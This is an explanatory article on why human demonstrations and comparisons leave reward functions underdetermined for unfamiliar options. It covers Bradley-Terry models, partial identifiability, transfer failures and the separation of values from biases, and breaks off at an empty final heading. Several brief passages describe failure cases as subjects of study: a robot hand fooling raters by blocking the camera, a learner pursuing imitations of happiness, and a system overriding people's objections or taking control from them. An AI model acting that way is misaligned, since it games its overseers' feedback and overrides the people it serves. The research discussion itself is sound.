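# Underdetermination of value judgments about unfamiliar options by human feedback and demonstrations

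## What does it mean for training data to leave a value judgment open?

A value model is a learned function that scores or ranks options by how good they are. Few people could write one by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is not clear how to express success as a function of the robot's sensors. Engineers therefore fit the function to records of what people did or to people's judgments about which of two things is better.

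Human feedback and demonstrations cover situations people have met or rated, but the value model fitted to them returns a score for anything. Several value models can fit all the evidence and still disagree about other cases. This is called underdetermination, and where it occurs, something other than the evidence determines the score. Econometricians have known a version of the problem since the 1990s, through trying to infer consumers' preferences from their choices. It matters for AI safety because a capable system may propose options that no human has evaluated.

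### Learning from what people do

A demonstration is a record of what a person did, used as evidence of what the person values. The simplest way to use it is to train a machine to copy the behaviour. The alternative, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and elsewhere, is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from the behaviour a reward function that would explain why the person acted that way. A reward function is a rule that gives each action in each situation a number.

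The programmer starts with a guess at the reward function and computes how someone trying to maximize that reward over time would behave. The programmer then compares this with the recorded behavior, adjusts the guess to reduce the mismatch, and repeats the process. The versions now common allow for human error by assuming that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value, so people may choose either of two actions with similar values but rarely make large mistakes.

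Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps. The trips revealed how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the function's recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The function was meant to apply beyond the recorded trips, but a new route through a city consists of roads much like the ones in the data.

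Behaviour is weaker evidence of a person's values than it looks, because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this key issue "degeneracy". The extreme case, which appears in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a reward of zero everywhere. Every action is then equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal. Probabilistic versions of inverse reinforcement learning exclude that function because it predicts random choices, but many others remain.

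### Learning from comparisons

People can recognise a good result in many tasks they could not perform, which is the reason to use preference comparisons, human judgments that one of two options is better. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, an agent acts in a simulator and a person watches two one-to-two-second clips of its behaviour. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare. A neural network adjusts its scores to fit these choices, the agent trains to earn high scores, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. The network is a reward model, which is a value model trained on human ratings or comparisons and used to train another system. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its surroundings, and the reward model scored the rest.

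To get from choices to scores, the method uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the model gives option A the score r(A) and option B the score r(B), then

P(person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal scores, the formula gives each a one-half probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the probability to 73 percent, a lead of 2 to 88 percent, and a lead of 5 to more than 99 percent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Training changes the network to lower its average penalty over the recorded comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. It is about 0.13 if the model put the chosen option 2 points ahead, and about 2.13 if the model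 put it 2 points behind.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how engineers usually build a reward model for language models. They take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Developers now also use a newer method that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics, but they still use reward models for preferences that are hard to quantify.

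One kind of ambiguity in these scores is harmless. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every option's score doesn't change any predicted choice. Christiano and colleagues called the position of the rewards "underdetermined" in this sense, and dealt with it by rescaling. The formula also doesn't require human values to be single numbers; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation to a more complex process. Ambiguity is harmful when it reverses a preference, which can happen even in a small example.

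### Comfort and freedom

Suppose the value of a way of life may depend on two features, comfort (c) and freedom (f), and that the two were equal in every option the raters saw, perhaps because money bought both. The value models c, f and 2c − f then assign the same value to each of those options, for example 5 when c = f = 5 and 8 when c = f = 8. They therefore predict the same choices with the same probabilities and receive the same penalty on every comparison in the data.

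Then someone proposes a new option with c = 10 and f = 0, such as an institution that meets every want and makes every decision. This option is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the cases the training data came from.

| Value model | Familiar option (c = 5, f = 5) | New option (c = 10, f = 0) | Predicted chance that a person picks the new option |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 5 | 10 | 99.3% |
| f | 5 | 0 | 0.7% |
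| 2c − f | 5 | 20 | over 99.9% |

Two of the models favour the institution and one rejects it, all with great confidence. Their extrapolations, meaning their judgments on off-distribution cases, differ even though no test on familiar options could tell the models apart. More data of the same sort would not help, because the three models agree on every option with c = f. Underdetermination that remains even with unlimited data of a given kind is called partial identifiability.

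Having raters choose between the familiar option and one with c = 6 and f = 4 would help. The three models predict that 73, 27 and 95 percent of raters will take the new option, so a few dozen answers would separate the models. But those answers would identify the true function only if we already knew it was a weighted sum of c and f. If the answers favoured c, they would fit the curved function c − 0.1(c − f)(c − f − 2) just as well, because it equals c on all the familiar options and on the new one. Yet that function scores the institution at 2, below the familiar life.

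When several functions fit the data equally well, a learning program still returns one of them, and whatever makes it choose that one is called its inductive bias. Suppose the program learns one weight for comfort and one for freedom, starting both at zero and adjusting them in small steps to reduce the penalty. Since c and f are always equal in the data, the weights always change by the same amount and finish at one half each. The institution then scores 5, the same as the familiar option. If a clerk instead records comfort in units half the size, a comfort of 5 enters the data as 10. The weight on comfort grows twice as fast as the weight on freedom, and they finish at 0.4 and 0.2. The institution now scores 8, higher than the familiar option, although nothing about comfort, freedom or the raters has changed. Real networks have richer biases than this, and some may track what people care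 about, but that has to be shown case by case. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made a similar point in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, that aligning an agent may take the right inductive bias as well as a large quantity of labelled data.

Features also coincide in practice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The raters saw flat images, in which a hand reaching the object looked the same as a hand placed between the camera and the object, and the system learned to place the hand there instead of grasping the object.

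### Why search goes where the models disagree

Even if options like the institution are rare, a system that looks for high scores will tend to find them. Suppose it can choose any way of life with c + f = 10. A system that maximises c or 2c − f picks c = 10 and f = 0, and one that maximises f picks c = 0 and f = 10. The three value models agree on the familiar option, in the middle of the range, and disagree most at these extremes. Casper and colleagues make the same point about real training: when engineers fit the reward model first and optimise against it afterwards, it is typically inaccurate off-distribution, which is where the trained system goes.

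A better search can find options further from human experience. Leike and colleagues cite move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game. This does little harm in Go, because the rules determine who won. No such rules exist for judging a new design for an economy, so the value model has to distinguish a brilliant solution from a degenerate one. Some new options also depend on features nobody thought to list. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) recounts the case of a search algorithm whose task was to build an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby machines.

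When a system drifts towards unfamiliar options, developers can show those options to raters and retrain it, as they already do. This works, and Leike and colleagues regard feedback during training as one of the main remedies for a reward model that an agent has learned to exploit. But it requires an option that someone can safely produce, or at least describe, and a rater who can judge it. Some outcomes are so bad that a system has to avoid them without ever having encountered them. Raters' judgment is also limited. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues report, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

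Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a problem for superintelligent systems much like the one in the comfort example. He imagined a training set in which happy people are rated high and people suffering pointlessly are rated low. In nearly all human experience, the things that look happy are about two metres tall and have moral worth. A learner could therefore value the look of happiness and, given enough power, fill the world with tiny machines that mimic it. He proposed that the learner notice features on which it has no data and ask its operators about them. But he recognised that a system with no sense of what matters might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about elevation, and ask whether brains are necessary only long after the operators had lost interest.

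### Data, people and action

Whether the data determine the function is one of three questions that are easy to confuse but call for different remedies. In the example they do not, and a rating of some option with more comfort than freedom would narrow the set of functions that fit.

Another question is whether people have a verdict for the function to match, where a verdict is an actual or hypothetical human judgment of how good an option is. Perhaps the raters would all reject the institution if they understood it. Or perhaps their answer would depend on who described it to them, and in what order. In the second case, no further rating could reveal the right score, because there would not yet be one. Philosophers debate a related puzzle about what it is to follow a rule in a case nobody has considered.

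The gap between these two questions shows up in Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). Shah defined ambitious value learning as learning, from human behaviour, an explicit function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system maximising it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. To see whether this could work even in principle, he assumed unlimited computing power and any data one liked, including the reactions of a person placed in an arbitrary simulated world with false memories of the life that led there. Under those assumptions, the data could cover almost every option. A commenter objected that a person with different life experiences ends up with different values, so the reactions might not add up to one consistent function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are today, with their real memories. He conceded that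 if new experiences make a different person with different values, the search for a true human utility function has a problem whatever the method. Others in the discussion thought that even a person's considered goals might depend on which arguments the person happened to hear.

A system might know how people would judge an option and still not act on that judgment. Soares compared this to contraception: people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they feel no duty to comply. A machine could likewise predict that people would hate an institution and build it anyway, and better ratings of institutions would not prevent this. The discussion here concerns the data and the people, and it covers a system's actions only where the evidence requires it, for example when an experiment shows that a system chose badly but not whether it misjudged the option or judged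 it correctly and chose it anyway.

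## Would unlimited demonstrations and comparisons settle the matter?

The comfort example is contrived because its raters never see comfort and freedom vary separately. Real data are messier, but even an unlimited amount would leave some ambiguity about a person's reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows this for several standard kinds of data, even assuming that the observer knows exactly how the person turns values into choices.

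### Which reward functions produce the same data

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. The world is in one of a finite number of states. When the person takes an action, the world moves to a next state with fixed probabilities. The reward function gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, which is a step from state s by action a to next state s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

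Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data a person with that reward function would produce in the long run. Reward functions with the same output form a class, and no amount of that data can distinguish between members of a class. A learner that makes no mistakes will choose a reward function in the same class as the true one, but only its inductive bias determines which.

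This ambiguity may not matter. Someone who wants the best route across town needs only a reward function that picks the same route as the true one. If g turns a reward function into the result somebody wants from it, the ambiguity is harmless when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). That is, every reward function in a class has to serve the intended use equally well. When this condition fails, the cause is usually the environment where the system will act, which is part of the intended use.

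### Three changes that can go unnoticed

Potential shaping attaches a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward function to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in a café and 0 everywhere else. The new function adds 9 for entering the café and subtracts 10 for leaving it. If the person leaves one step later, the discount shrinks the 10 to 9 and the two cancel. Longer visits also add up to zero, because each extra step inside subtracts 1 before discounting. Over a whole history, shaping only subtracts the Φ of the starting state, so it can't change which course of action is best from there.

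S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same. Suppose a job posting sends people to one of two towns with equal chance. One reward function gives 1 to each town, and another gives 11 to the first and −9 to the second. Both average 1, so two people with these reward functions would accept the posting equally often, even though one doesn't care which town they get and the other dreads the second.

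Masking changes the reward arbitrarily on some set of transitions. The two sets that matter here are impossible transitions, where the action never leads from the first state to the next, and unreachable transitions, which can never occur from any starting state. The unreachable transitions include all the impossible ones and some possible ones.

### What each kind of data leaves open

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open |
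|---|---|
| Records of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states the person visits; rewards elsewhere are nearly free |
| Records of someone who errs, but rarely makes costly errors | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution, and every reward on an unreachable transition |
| Noisy comparisons of clips, which may start anywhere and have any length | Every reward on an impossible transition |
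| Noisy comparisons of whole histories from a starting state | Potential shaping with the same Φ in all starting states, and every reward on an unreachable transition |

Optimal behaviour reveals which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues assume that the person sometimes takes every optimal action, so an action the person never takes must be worse. This excludes the all-zero reward function, under which every action is optimal. But even an observer who knew what the person would do in every state couldn't tell how much better one action is than another. An observer who sees only what the person did knows even less. If a woman never leaves her valley, she shows that leaving isn't worth it to her, all things considered. The rewards outside could be almost anything, as long as the hardship of the journey outweighs them.

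The second row of the table assumes the error model described earlier, and a person who fits it is called Boltzmann-rational. This person's errors help the observer, because the frequency of each error shows how much worse that choice is than the best one. Over an unlimited time, the person also tries everything within reach. If an observer knew the person's choice probabilities in all states, the only remaining ambiguities would be shaping and redistribution. Records of actual behaviour also leave the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly finds that, in worlds with infinitely many states, behaviour identifies rewards only up to potential shaping and changes on events that have probability zero.

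Noisy comparisons of clips are the most informative data in the table. The rater can compare a one-step clip with a clip of zero length, which has zero reward. If p is the share of answers that favour the one-step clip, the Bradley-Terry formula gives its reward as log(p / (1 − p)), up to a scale that depends on how noisy the rater is. A share of 73 percent means a reward of about 1. Repeating this for every possible transition recovers the reward function except on impossible transitions.

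The method depends on the raters' errors having exactly the assumed form. An error-free rater would tell us less, because the answers would show only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are in value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of choosing between a safe 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. A rater who always picks the better outcome ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9, but the gamble is worth taking only in the first case.

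None of the three noisy sources constrains the rewards listed in its last column entry. If nobody can reach a transition, rewards of a million and minus a million fit the data equally well, and nothing in the fit shows that the value is meaningless. Combining the sources doesn't help with impossible transitions, because every source that Skalse and colleagues examine leaves those rewards undetermined. Their results do not cover raters who judge descriptions of things the environment could never produce. Those judgments might supply the missing information, if people can make them reliably.

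Skalse and colleagues find that if a system will act in the same environment the data came from, most of these sources are sufficient for computing the best behaviour. The main exception is error-free comparisons. Transitions that were unreachable when the data was collected are also unreachable for the system, so it doesn't matter what rewards its reward function gives them.

### What happens in a different environment

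Suppose an AI system now runs the job posting and always sends people to the second town. Under the rewards (1, 1), the posting is still worth 1, but under (11, −9) it is worth −9. No number of demonstrations from the old arrangement could have shown which rewards were right.

The rewards 11 and −9 are one example of many. For any value L, the rewards (2 − L, L) fit the old data and give the posting the value L in the new environment. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version for any true reward function, any two environments, and any target values for the actions. Some reward function has the same averages as the true one in the first environment and matches the targets in the second, for every state and action where the two environments' probabilities differ. For each action, the rewards must satisfy two equations, one to preserve the old average and one to hit the new target. These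 equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

The theorem applies however small the difference between the environments is, but small differences are dangerous mainly when the learner allows extreme rewards. If the chance of the second town rises only from 50 to 51 percent, making the posting worth −9 takes rewards of 501 and −499. If we know that no reward is larger than 11 in either direction, the same shift can move the posting's value only to somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. Large differences are dangerous even with this limit, since a posting that always leads to the second town could be worth anything from −9 to 11.

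The theorem covers both optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, because these depend on averages over next states. It doesn't cover noisy comparisons of clips, because the rater sees which town the person ends up in and can object to it. But if the old posting never led to the second town, that transition was impossible in training, so comparisons don't constrain its reward either.

The theorem applies only if the reward depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting the reward in this way may or may not be warranted.

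Even where this restriction on rewards is warranted, transfer can fail, because potential shaping causes a similar error. Let γ be 0.9 again, and let an altered function add 4.5 for accepting the posting and subtract 10 for moving on from the second town one step later. Under the old odds, the subtraction happens half the time and amounts to 9 after discounting, so on average it cancels the 4.5. If everyone goes to the second town, the altered function values accepting 4.5 too low. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards of this restricted kind and also reports that a reward learned in one environment transfers only to environments similar enough in the relevant respects.

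In all these cases, the two environments have the same states but differ in the odds. Skalse and colleagues remark that when the reachable states are very different, no guarantee is possible and the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. An option unlike anything people have experienced is closer to that case than to the job posting.

### Data from more than one environment

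Watching people choose under different odds can help tell the two sets of rewards apart. Suppose a second office runs the same posting but sends four people in five to the second town. The rewards (1, 1) still average 1, but (11, −9) now average −5, so people who hold the second set will start to decline the posting. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the behavior of experts in different environments, or with different discount factors, to reveal the reward up to a constant. It also gives conditions under which the data are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous.

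Two environments can be enough if they differ in the right ways. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where the expert performs next. It first tries each available environment in turn, then requests demonstrations where they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For environments outside the available set, their guarantee includes an error that more data can't remove.

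Combining kinds of feedback can also help. Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources always do better together than either alone if each rules out something the other leaves open. For example, one could combine the long-run values of actions, which S′-redistribution doesn't change, with the total rewards of whole histories, which some potential shaping doesn't change. But they add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, likewise find that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves the reward ambiguous. In their small test world, five demonstrations narrowed the candidates more than five comparisons did, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most. Their algorithm therefore picks environments first, then the feedback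 within each. In environments the algorithm had not used, its learned rewards did better than rewards learned from uniformly chosen feedback.

All this works when somebody can set up the right environments. Villin and colleagues mention a robotics lab that changes the mass or friction of an object, which is cheap. It would be expensive and unethical to give people comfort without freedom and record what they do, and a new kind of economy can't be tested in a laboratory. Adding more environments leaves fewer options unfamiliar, but a capable system may still propose one of those that remain.

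### Choosing while several reward functions still fit

Most existing methods arbitrarily pick one reward function compatible with the feedback and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all the compatible ones. For each decision the system might make, their method finds the compatible reward function under which that decision would do worst, then chooses the decision with the least bad worst case. The size of that worst case also measures how uninformative the feedback was for the intended purpose.

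In a simulated example of this, a person named Alice travels along a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A program must estimate how much more she likes a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. It isn't given her values, only six pieces of feedback consistent with them, each a demonstration or a comparison. The reward functions compatible with this feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The program estimates 0.2, the midpoint, which guarantees an error of at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary compatible function would guarantee only an error of at most 1.64.

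The guarantee is valid but weak. The range includes both negative and positive values, so the feedback doesn't even settle which policy Alice prefers. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If rewards had no limit, the worst case for an option that involves an unreachable transition would be infinitely bad.

Planning for the worst case doesn't always mean keeping to familiar options. In the comfort example, the candidates were c, f and 2c − f. A system that declines the institution loses 15 points if 2c − f is right, while one that builds it loses 5 points if f is right. Under Lazzati and Metelli's rule, a system choosing between the two would therefore build it. But adding 2f − c, which also fits every familiar option, makes the two worst cases equal at 15, so the decision depends on which functions someone thought to include.

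Another proposal, from *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), is to minimise the average error over the compatible set instead of the worst error. This reduces the influence of any one extreme candidate. But an average requires weights, and the data cannot distinguish the candidates any further, so the weights must come from another source.

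### What raters are judging

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how people turn values into choices. People make mistakes that fit no simple formula, but even when raters are consistent, a learner can go wrong if it misunderstands what the raters are judging.

Most systems that learn from comparisons of clips assume that raters judge them by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that this is often wrong. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops before the crash. In another, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

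They propose that raters go by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available decisions. Let V(s) be the most that someone can expect to gain from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the most they can expect after first taking action a. Then

regret of a clip = the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over its steps

Each step adds zero to this sum if it is optimal and a positive amount otherwise. The probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is given by the Bradley-Terry formula, with regret(2) − regret(1) in place of the difference in scores.

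The two models identify different things. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons by regret, covering all pairs of clips of a given length, always reveal a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, even if the raters never err. Partial return offers no such guarantee. The gamble with a win of 11 or 9 is one counterexample. Another comes from adding a constant to every score, which stops being harmless when the scores belong to single steps and tasks vary in length. If each step on the way to a goal costs 1, the best plan is to get there quickly. Add 2 to every step and each one earns 1, so the best plan is never to arrive. Comparisons between clips of equal length come out the same under both functions. (Skalse and colleagues escape this problem by allowing clips of different lengths, including zero.)

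A learner with the wrong model can also lose information that the raters had. If declining the posting with rewards 11 and −9 is worth 0, accepting is the right decision on average, so raters who judge by regret are equally content with a clip that ends in either town. A learner that assumes partial return infers that they value the two towns equally. When the system starts to send everyone to the second town, the learned function still ranks accepting above declining, although accepting is now worth −9. The transfer theorem did not apply to clip comparisons because raters could object to the outcome, but these raters had no reason to object because they were judging the decision.

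Whether regret or partial return better describes people's choices seems to depend partly on how they are asked. Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers who watched a vehicle make deliveries on a grid. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) then tried to change which quantity raters use. They taught all participants the same rewards for a similar game and showed some of them each clip's partial return or its regret. Those participants' answers moved towards the quantity they were shown. Training people to work out one of the two had a similar effect within the same game. The effect of training in partial return carried over to a new game, but the effect of training in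 regret did not, perhaps because participants were tired. Changing only the wording of the question worked in some settings but not in others.

Developers could use this to make raters fit the model that the algorithm assumes, but a closer fit didn't always improve the result. The learner did comparatively poorly with data from people trained in partial return. Regret is also difficult to apply to unfamiliar options, because the rater must recognise the best course of action. This is less realistic where people have less expertise, as Knox and colleagues concede, and nobody has expertise in a way of life that no one has tried.

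## Can what people value be separated from the mistakes they make?

People procrastinate, misjudge odds and overlook things. An observer who doesn't know in advance how a person errs has to infer both what the person wants and how they fall short of it from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

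We can model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's skills, habits and biases. Together they produce the person's policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows π has to find p and R, but π alone can't determine R, because for every reward function there is some planner that produces π from it. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π, which proves the claim.

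### Four explanations of a lost game

Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can capture it in three moves, and she loses the game. Most people would say she wanted to win and didn't look far enough ahead. Other pairs of a reward (what she wants) and a planner (how she chooses moves to get it) would produce the same move, and every other move she would make in any game.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What a strong engine does with this reward |
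|---|---|---|---|
| She blundered | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Looks two moves ahead and picks the best move | Wins |
| She wanted to lose | −1 for a win, 1 for a loss | Looks two moves ahead and picks the worst move | Loses on purpose |
| She wanted to play exactly those moves | 1 for any move she would make, 0 for others | Perfectly rational | Plays her moves |
| She wanted nothing | Always 0 | Plays her moves whatever the reward | Anything at all |

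The explanation that she wanted to lose fits her play because it also assumes she picks the worst move for that goal, which is the best move for winning. Offering her an easy checkmate doesn't help tell the explanations apart, because she would take it under both. Asking her what she wants doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that always picks the worst option could make her say the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last two in the table degenerate. When the planner is known, observing the person in new environments often reduces the remaining ambiguity. It doesn't reduce this one, because the policy already specifies what she does in every environment.

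### From copying her to playing for her

A program that only imitates the player can use any of the four explanations, since they predict the same moves. The choice matters when a much stronger program plays on her behalf and reaches positions she could never have reached. Depending on which explanation it uses, that program wins, loses on purpose, plays no better than she does, or has no aim.

Christiano made this point in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system had to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought even this easy version of the problem was far from solved. A perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces the person's behaviour, including the mistakes. To do better than the person,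 the system also needs a model of those mistakes, so that it can work out which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". He thought a simple one could be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

Hedging between the explanations doesn't help much. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a program can fall short of the player's wishes by at most 2 points a game. If it wins half its games, it falls short by 1 on average whether she wants to win or to lose. If it wins more or fewer, it falls short by more than 1 on average in one of the two cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, that whatever a system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

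It is clear what most chess players want, but less clear what people want when they refuse the institution from the comfort example, which meets every want and makes every decision. If they refuse it after seeing a description, they may value freedom, or they may value comfort and have a bias against anything new. A system that assumes the bias could build the institution over their objections and treat this as correcting a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system serving an irrational person's preferences can gain by taking control away from the person. Showing people a new option therefore isn't enough to learn what they value, because someone still has to decide whether their response reflects their values or a mistake.

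### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any pair that fits the player into a program for her policy. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanations that she wanted nothing and that she wanted to play exactly those moves are both close to this minimum, since each needs only that program and a few extra instructions. The explanation that she wanted to lose is about as long as the one that she blundered, since two minus signs turn one into the other. All this assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and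 Mindermann also considered measures that count running time, and found that the argument from simplicity still fails under them.

They also conjecture that a sensible pair, one that matches human judgments about rationality, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In support, they point out that a sensible pair has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

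But even if the sensible planner and reward have a long description, the shortest program for a person's policy might still work by applying that planner to that reward. The description of every degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra instructions, so a search for the shortest program would find the sensible pair first. This requires the brain to contain something like a planner and a reward function, which Christiano doubted. He described human decisions as the product of a mess of interacting processes, and thought the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises was something like reproductive success. Even if he was wrong, simplicity would hardly distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

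### Building in assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about the reward or the planner, which nobody can deduce from observation alone. One example is that people usually do better at getting what they want than at getting its opposite. That assumption rules out the explanation that the player wanted to lose, but not that she wanted to play exactly those moves. The Boltzmann model is also a normative assumption, since it specifies how people err.

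A wrong assumption about people's biases can lead a system to do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student does this because people tend to underestimate how long tasks take. But a system that assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

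In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) found that an adversary could construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Under those assumptions, a better model of people's psychology would give a better estimate of their values. But we can't judge how close a model is to the truth by how well it predicts behaviour, since all four explanations of the chess game predict perfectly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) specifies exactly which errors several standard models of behaviour tolerate, and concludes that ambiguity and misspecification will never realistically disappear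 except possibly in very narrow domains.

A person's bias can help an observer infer what the person values, if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole regardless of the rewards beyond it. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which reward is larger.

Another idea is to watch how people change with practice, since a chess player who wants to win should blunder less next year. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning, such as a film-goer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, the observer can learn at most which choice is best, as with someone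 who never errs. If the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula and the person's own estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, the observer can also estimate the size of the rewards, with a guaranteed limit on the error. Both cases assume that practice brings people closer to what they want. Without that assumption, a chess player's improvement could also mean that the player wants to lose and is getting worse at losing.

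### Learning how people err

A programmer can let the system learn a person's bias from tasks where the person's goal is known, instead of choosing the bias by hand. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people who moved around a grid with seven rewards or penalties. Some were rational, some saw only nearby rewards, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some gave in to temptation on the way to a larger reward. Each kind also had a version that made random errors. A neural network learned how these people planned from 7,000 cases with known goals, then inferred the goals in 1,000 other cases.

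| What the network assumed or learned | Share of the maximum reward earned by planning for the inferred goals |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the biases from cases with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned biases and goals together, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned biases and goals together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

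We would expect the last result from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When the network learned the planner and the goals together, with nothing to favour a rational planner, it fitted the behaviour but the goals it learned were almost useless.

The network was also an imperfect planner. Shah and colleagues tried an exact planner that assumed near-perfect rationality. For all six kinds of people who made no random errors, it did better than the network that had learned from known goals. But it earned less than 10 percent of the maximum for two of the kinds who made random errors. They judged that the neural planner's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, although better planners might change that.

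A harder limitation is that the method needs known goals and assumes that people err in the same way across similar tasks. Chess has a known goal, at least for players who are trying to win. When people choose between ways of life, somebody has to judge what they were aiming for, which is another normative assumption. Shah and colleagues also expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task, so a bias learned from chess might be little help in understanding how someone judges an institution.

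### Looking inside the head

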